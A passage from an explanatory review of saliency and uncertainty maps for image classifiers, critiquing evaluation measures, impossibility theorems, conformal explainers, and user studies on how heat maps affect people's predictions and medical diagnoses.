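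**Feature flipping** is the pixel-removal test. It blurs MNIST pixels, or replaces wine measurements with plausible values from the training data, and measures the area under the uncertainty curve. The reported MNIST results are inconsistent. A figure caption says dropconnect has higher, and therefore worse, scores than dropout. But the table lists 0.490 to 0.512 for dropconnect and 0.745 to 0.749 for dropout, and the text also describes dropconnect as better, so the caption is probably wrong.

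The difference still doesn't show that dropconnect produces more faithful maps. To save computation, Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer, but dropout to all the fully connected layers. The maps for the two versions therefore explain different uncertainties, and one version may respond differently to blurring. Within each version, the four saliency methods differ by at most 0.022.

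### Whether added uncertainty reaches the map

The remaining measures concern what Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty in the classifier shows up in the map. For **relative rank improvement**, they make part of the input unusual and check whether it moves up the map's ranking. In MNIST they inverted the colours of 25 random patches per picture. If a feature moves from rank $r$ to rank $r'$, where rank 1 is the most important, its score is

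$$\frac{r-r'}{r}$$

The scoring formula favours negative averages. A feature that rises from rank 20 to rank 10 scores 0.5, but one that falls from rank 10 to rank 20 scores −1, so these equal and opposite moves average −0.25. The MNIST averages of −0.14 to −0.44 therefore don't necessarily mean that the altered patches fell in rank, which would be the opposite of what a good map should show. For 11 features, the expected score is about −0.65 if the ranks before and after are unrelated. SHAP's −0.50 on the wine data is therefore close to chance, and LIME's −2.01 is much worse.

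The colour inversion may also lower the map's score. If black is encoded as zero, methods that multiply by the pixel value give a black pixel zero saliency in every sample, and so zero variance. A white stroke that turns black then falls to the bottom of the ranking, however much uncertainty the change causes. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the poor scores come from the maps or from the measure.

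**Uncertainty conveyance similarity** compares the map with an approximate formula for what dropout should do to it. Dropping unit $j$, with activation $a_j$, happens with probability $q$ and changes the activation by $-a_j$. If the saliency $e_i$ of pixel $i$ responds linearly to such changes, its variance is

$$q(1-q)\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2a_j^2$$

High similarity shows only that the sampled variance agrees with this formula, not that either explains the prediction's uncertainty. For the wine network with dropconnect, the output and the Integrated Gradients saliency values are both linear in the last layer's weights. The formula is then exact apart from sampling error, so the score of 0.99 follows from this linearity and is little evidence that the map is faithful. The formula also keeps only the variance of each pixel, so the measure can't detect errors from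 ignoring the covariances.

The two kinds of conveyance measure were almost uncorrelated. On the wine data, the correlations between them across examples ranged from −0.11 to 0.09, and on MNIST they were also near zero. Schiller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measures provide complementary information. Noise could also explain the low correlations. On MNIST, relative rank improvement ranked the methods very differently from one picture to the next, with an average agreement of only 0.025.

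Feature flipping was unreliable on MNIST too. When two saliency methods were used to rank the same pictures by their scores, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.82 on the wine data. Schiller and colleagues warn that removing high-uncertainty features may introduce new uncertainty, and they call for better measures of correctness. Their results support this warning more clearly than any ranking of the maps.

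### Small pictures and small networks

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels and a CIFAR or SVHN picture has 1,024, while a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 to 64 times as many. Jeong and colleagues also used Imagenette pictures of 320 by 320 pixels, but these come from only ten classes that are easy to tell apart. Schiller and colleagues used a network with two convolutional blocks for MNIST, and Wang and colleagues used similarly small networks for MNIST and SVHN. The largest network in these tests of uncertainty maps was an 18-layer ResNet.

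The ranking of methods can change even between small datasets. In the blurring test with the 5 per cent limit, δ-CLUE was the best of the eight maps on MNIST and the worst on SVHN, probably because its generative model can reproduce digits on a plain background but is worse at reproducing photographs. None of the three studies tested a vision transformer or a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they give little reason to expect the same ranking for such models.

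### What the impossibility theorems cover

Saliency maps also have a theoretical limit that larger experiments would not remove. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider using a map to answer questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if a feature increased. They assume that the method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, and that the model could be any member of a moderately rich family of functions, which neural networks easily satisfy. They prove that, in the worst case, no rule for answering such questions from the map does better than random guessing.

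A one-pixel picture shows why completeness doesn't help. The pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. One model computes $2x$. Another rises with a slope of 4 until $x=0.375$ and then falls with a slope of −4. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture, so any complete method must give the pixel the value 1 in both. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Completeness ties the map only to the outputs at the baseline and the picture, and a model's output between and around those points can be almost anything.

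The theorem applies to functions, whether their output is a class score or an uncertainty. Predictive entropy must stay between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, but the two curves in the example can be shrunk to fit this range. Integrated Gradients or SHAP applied to the entropy therefore has the same weakness. So does a covariance map built from Integrated Gradients, because two ensembles whose networks have the same individual maps also have the same covariances, even if the networks respond differently to small changes.

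The theorem does not cover the entropy-gradient map, which is not complete and would correctly distinguish the two slopes. It also does not cover UA-Backprop, which is complete but not linear. This exemption does not count in UA-Backprop's favour, because normalisation alone makes it complete.

The result concerns what can be reliably concluded from a map without knowing more about the model. It doesn't show that maps of ordinary trained networks are usually wrong, since these networks may rarely bend as sharply as the second model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For example, to find out whether brightening a pixel would make a classifier less certain, one can brighten it and check whether the entropy of the prediction rises.

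### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, make such repeated runs part of the explanation method. The method keeps the top-ranked pixels of a map, replaces the rest with a neutral value, and aims to preserve the predicted class at a rate the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that a new example has a known, small probability of exceeding the permitted error.

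For each held-out picture $i$, the method finds the highest threshold $\sigma_i$ at which the pixels above it are enough for the classifier to predict the same class as for the full picture. It then sets one common threshold low enough that nearly all the $\sigma_i$ are at least as high. With 999 held-out pictures and a 95 per cent target, at least 949 of the $\sigma_i$ must be at or above the common threshold. The explanation for a new picture consists of every pixel above that threshold.

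In tests with ResNet50, a 50-layer network, the measured rates often fell short of the target. With plain saliency maps and a 95 per cent target, the classifier kept its prediction for 84.5 to 89.9 per cent of pictures across five datasets. When the method kept whole superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, the rates for saliency maps rose to 91.7 to 96.3 per cent.

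The shortfall could come from a gap in the proof, which assumes that if a few pixels preserve the prediction, adding more will not change it. But in a three-pixel image, a classifier might predict "cat" from the brightest pixel alone, "dog" from the brightest two and "cat" from all three. The calibration records the threshold that keeps one pixel, and the proof treats any lower threshold as safe, even though the threshold that keeps two pixels changes the prediction. Scattered pixels are probably more prone to such reversals than coherent regions.

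Even a valid guarantee would not show that the map ranks the pixels well, because keeping the whole picture always preserves the prediction. A bad ranking makes the explanation larger instead. With individual pixels, plain saliency had to keep between 67 and 98 per cent of the picture in the same five datasets. FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate SHAP values quickly, kept 19 per cent on pictures of dogs and cats, but Alkhatib and Lowry measured a rate of just 88.7 per cent there.

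The guarantee covers the predicted class, so it doesn't apply directly to uncertainty maps. One could adapt it by requiring the kept pixels to preserve the mutual information to within, say, 10 per cent. The calibration would then have to check every lower threshold too, because adding pixels can raise or lower the uncertainty.

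## What people can and cannot learn from the maps

Automated tests such as pixel removal don't involve the person who reads the map. A person might use a heat map to predict the classifier's output, to notice when the classifier is wrong, to discover that it depends on a false cue, or to decide when to ask for a second opinion. A map can help with one of these tasks and hinder another.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

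Yang and colleagues showed 631 people photographs and asked which of two labels a ResNet50 classifier had given each one. One of the two was the true label. The classifier had been wrong about two thirds of the photographs, and the participants got no feedback.

People who saw no explanation mostly assumed that the classifier would agree with them, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They predicted 85 per cent of its correct answers but only 33 per cent of its mistakes. The more familiar the categories, the worse people were at predicting mistakes. The next table compares the group that saw no explanation with a group that saw both saliency maps and helpful example pictures.

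| Share of answers predicted | No explanation | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the unusually high number of mistakes. If the rates in the first two rows also held for a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would correctly predict 80 per cent of its answers without an explanation and 75 per cent with one. At these rates, explanations would make people's predictions less accurate overall for any classifier that is right more than about 64 per cent of the time.

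Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect of the maps separately from the examples. The maps reduced the odds of a participant choosing the true label by about 35 per cent when the classifier was wrong and about 43 per cent when it was right. So the maps made people more likely to expect a mistake, but apparently no better at telling which photographs the classifier had got wrong. This effect can still be useful, because it was greatest for familiar categories, where people trust the classifier most. But a written warning that the classifier makes mistakes might do the same.

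Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people read a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. They asked separate groups to outline the regions that matter for each label. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the average outline for label $c$, the theory predicts

$$P(c\mid \text{map})\propto P(c)\,e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$$

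where $P(c)$ is the share of people who expect label $c$ without a map, and $\lambda$ is a constant fitted to the answers. Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a flagpole, and 70 per cent of people expect the label "barn". If the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the outline for "barn" and 0.8 to the outline for "flagpole", then with $\lambda=3$ the share expecting "barn" falls to 34 per cent.

In a test of the theory, 41 people saw 89 photographs without maps and 46 people saw the same photographs with maps. The maps raised people's accuracy in making predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it. The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers.

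If people read every heat map this way, they may misread uncertainty maps. Someone who sees a dog's muzzle highlighted on an uncertainty map might think the muzzle is why the classifier predicted "dog", although the map marks it as a source of uncertainty. This is speculative, because the experiment included only saliency maps.

An irrelevant map can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Some saw an explanation, some saw none, and some saw an older kind of saliency map that only predicts where people look. People who saw this irrelevant map did worse than people who saw no explanation.

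### Noticing a wrong prediction

Most of the evidence on wrong predictions comes from radiology. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

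Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but this average combines gains and losses. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the suggestion, which a doctor can't know in advance. When a good explanation accompanied a wrong suggestion, or a poor explanation accompanied a right one, saliency maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with no explanation. When the two matched, people were 4.5 points more accurate with a map and text together than with a map alone.

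A clinically correct explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and a faithful map can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. If a classifier bases a wrong diagnosis on the right part of the lung, a faithful map will mark the region a doctor would expect.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. On average, participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked the system with written explanations first and the one with saliency maps last, below the one with no explanation. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with maps. Researchers still measure opinions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a gradient map made them trust a classification, but such ratings don't show whether the trust was justified.

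*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports responses collected in 2021 from 40 radiographers and 54 students. They judged X-rays of arms and hands first without AI help, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Participants' accuracy | No AI feedback | After the map | After the diagnosis and confidence |
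|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Fracture or other abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The map did not help even when the AI was right. One likely reason is that a map without a diagnosis doesn't show whether the AI classified the bone as normal or broken. The three steps always came in the same order, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of each kind of feedback from the effect of looking again.

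In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other kind of explanation. Even with the best method, which combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, 32 per cent of diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent partly false. But each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per method, so the differences between methods may come from the cases.

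Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it comes without a map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. A study of the harm a map does therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same advice without the map.

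Marking a location can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks on suspected aneurysms. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers judged unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while very experienced readers did not change their judgement. The study did not test saliency maps, but a bright spot on one could have a similar effect.

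Some results are favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to see either an AI score or the same score with a heat map, and reports that the explanations improved performance across 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM, but they had already read the same scans once without it, so the 2024 design isolates the effect of the map much better.

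The results are mixed for medical AI in general. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, including explanations other than heat maps. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

### Finding a false cue that nobody has mentioned

Saliency maps have a reputation for revealing false cues, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find such a cue if they don't already know about it. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend various dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers depended on an artificial cue. The researchers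 warned one group about possible false cues but not the other.

The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how strongly a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects a class.

| Participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
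| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the cue is unknown. This conclusion is slightly too strong for SmoothGrad, because people who saw its maps rated the flawed classifier one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. Still, their rating of 3 for the flawed classifier is neutral, and someone that undecided might well approve it for use.

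Part of the difficulty comes from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the dog classifiers, the structural similarity was 0.71 when the classifier depended on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so a bright tag doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. The maps were also poor at revealing a blurred background, which is harder to recognise as a cue than a tag.

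A map can't mark the tag if the picture doesn't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect a cue to choose pictures that contain it and to compute the map for the class linked to that cue. Someone who didn't already suspect a cue wouldn't know which pictures to choose.

The researchers themselves identified the flawed classifiers without using maps. They added the cue to pictures and counted how many of the classifier's predictions switched to the class linked to that cue. They called a classifier flawed if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did. Anyone who suspects a particular cue can run the same test.

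*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods but doesn't test whether people notice the cues.

### Deciding when to ask for a second opinion

A person deciding whether a picture needs a second opinion needs to know how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and a single confidence number can express this. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) summarises several studies of such numbers. In one, low displayed uncertainty raised people's trust and high displayed uncertainty lowered it, even when the system was behaving correctly. One study found that people worked faster when the displayed uncertainty was low, and another found that displaying uncertainty could slow them down.

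People therefore respond to the number, but this helps them only if the number predicts errors well. In one of Rainey and colleagues' examples, the AI was 99.3 per cent confident in a wrong diagnosis, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a second reader would have missed this error.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with an uncertainty map or an explanation-variance map than with a confidence number. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes a study by Evans and colleagues that comes fairly close. They showed pathologists which areas of an image had determined whether the AI's confidence was high or low. About 70 per cent agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10 per cent disagreed. But an explanation of low confidence should sometimes make a doctor trust a prediction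 less, so a general rise in trust doesn't show that the pathologists used the information well.

The studies of confidence numbers don't imply that people would benefit from seeing where the uncertainty comes from. Location might help with a different decision, such as whether to photograph a mole again without the hair that covers it. An experiment could give three groups the prediction and a confidence number, then add the picture's uncertainty map for the second group and another picture's map for the third. If the second group made no better decisions than the first, the map would have no practical value for that task. The third group would show whether people notice that a map is irrelevant.

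### How the display can hide the amount of uncertainty

An uncertainty map shown without a number can hide how uncertain the classifier is, because software often divides each map by its own highest value. In the following example, two pictures each have an uncertainty map with three regions whose values add up to the entropy.

| | Nearly certain prediction | Very uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
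| Probability of "cat" | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Entropy | 0.0079 | 0.673 |
| Values for ear, muzzle and background | 0.0047, 0.0024, 0.0008 | 0.404, 0.202, 0.067 |
| Values after normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.17 | 1, 0.5, 0.17 |

The second prediction has 85 times as much entropy as the first, but the two heat maps are identical. A cut-off at 20 per cent of the maximum, like those in the deepfake study, would not distinguish them either, because it would hide the background in both.

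Dividing both maps by the same number would solve the problem here. If we divide by 0.404, the brightest region of the first map is only 0.012 and looks black. Using the same divisor doesn't work for entropy-gradient maps, because they can be fainter for an uncertain prediction than for a confident one. The safest solution for any uncertainty map is to print the entropy next to it.

Some software also subtracts the lowest value before dividing. A map whose values all lie between 0.500 and 0.503 then runs from 0 to 1, so an almost uniform map appears to have a strong pattern.

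Scaling each map separately is still common in medical work. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) scales its Grad-CAM maps to the range 0 to 1 and calls the brightest regions hotspots. It correctly describes the values as relative. But if the software scales each map separately, the brightest pixel in any non-uniform map gets the value 1, however weak the evidence, so hotspots can't be compared between patients' scans.

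The colour scale can also mislead. The popular "jet" scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and the changes of hue can look like sharp borders where the values change gradually. Yang and colleagues compared jet maps with a display that blurs the unimportant parts of the picture, and found no significant difference in how well people predicted the classifier. Both displays used the same underlying maps, so the comparison did not test the effect of normalisation.

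Coloured overlays obscure the image beneath them. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) recommends placing the original image beside the map, so that a radiologist can check what is in the bright region.
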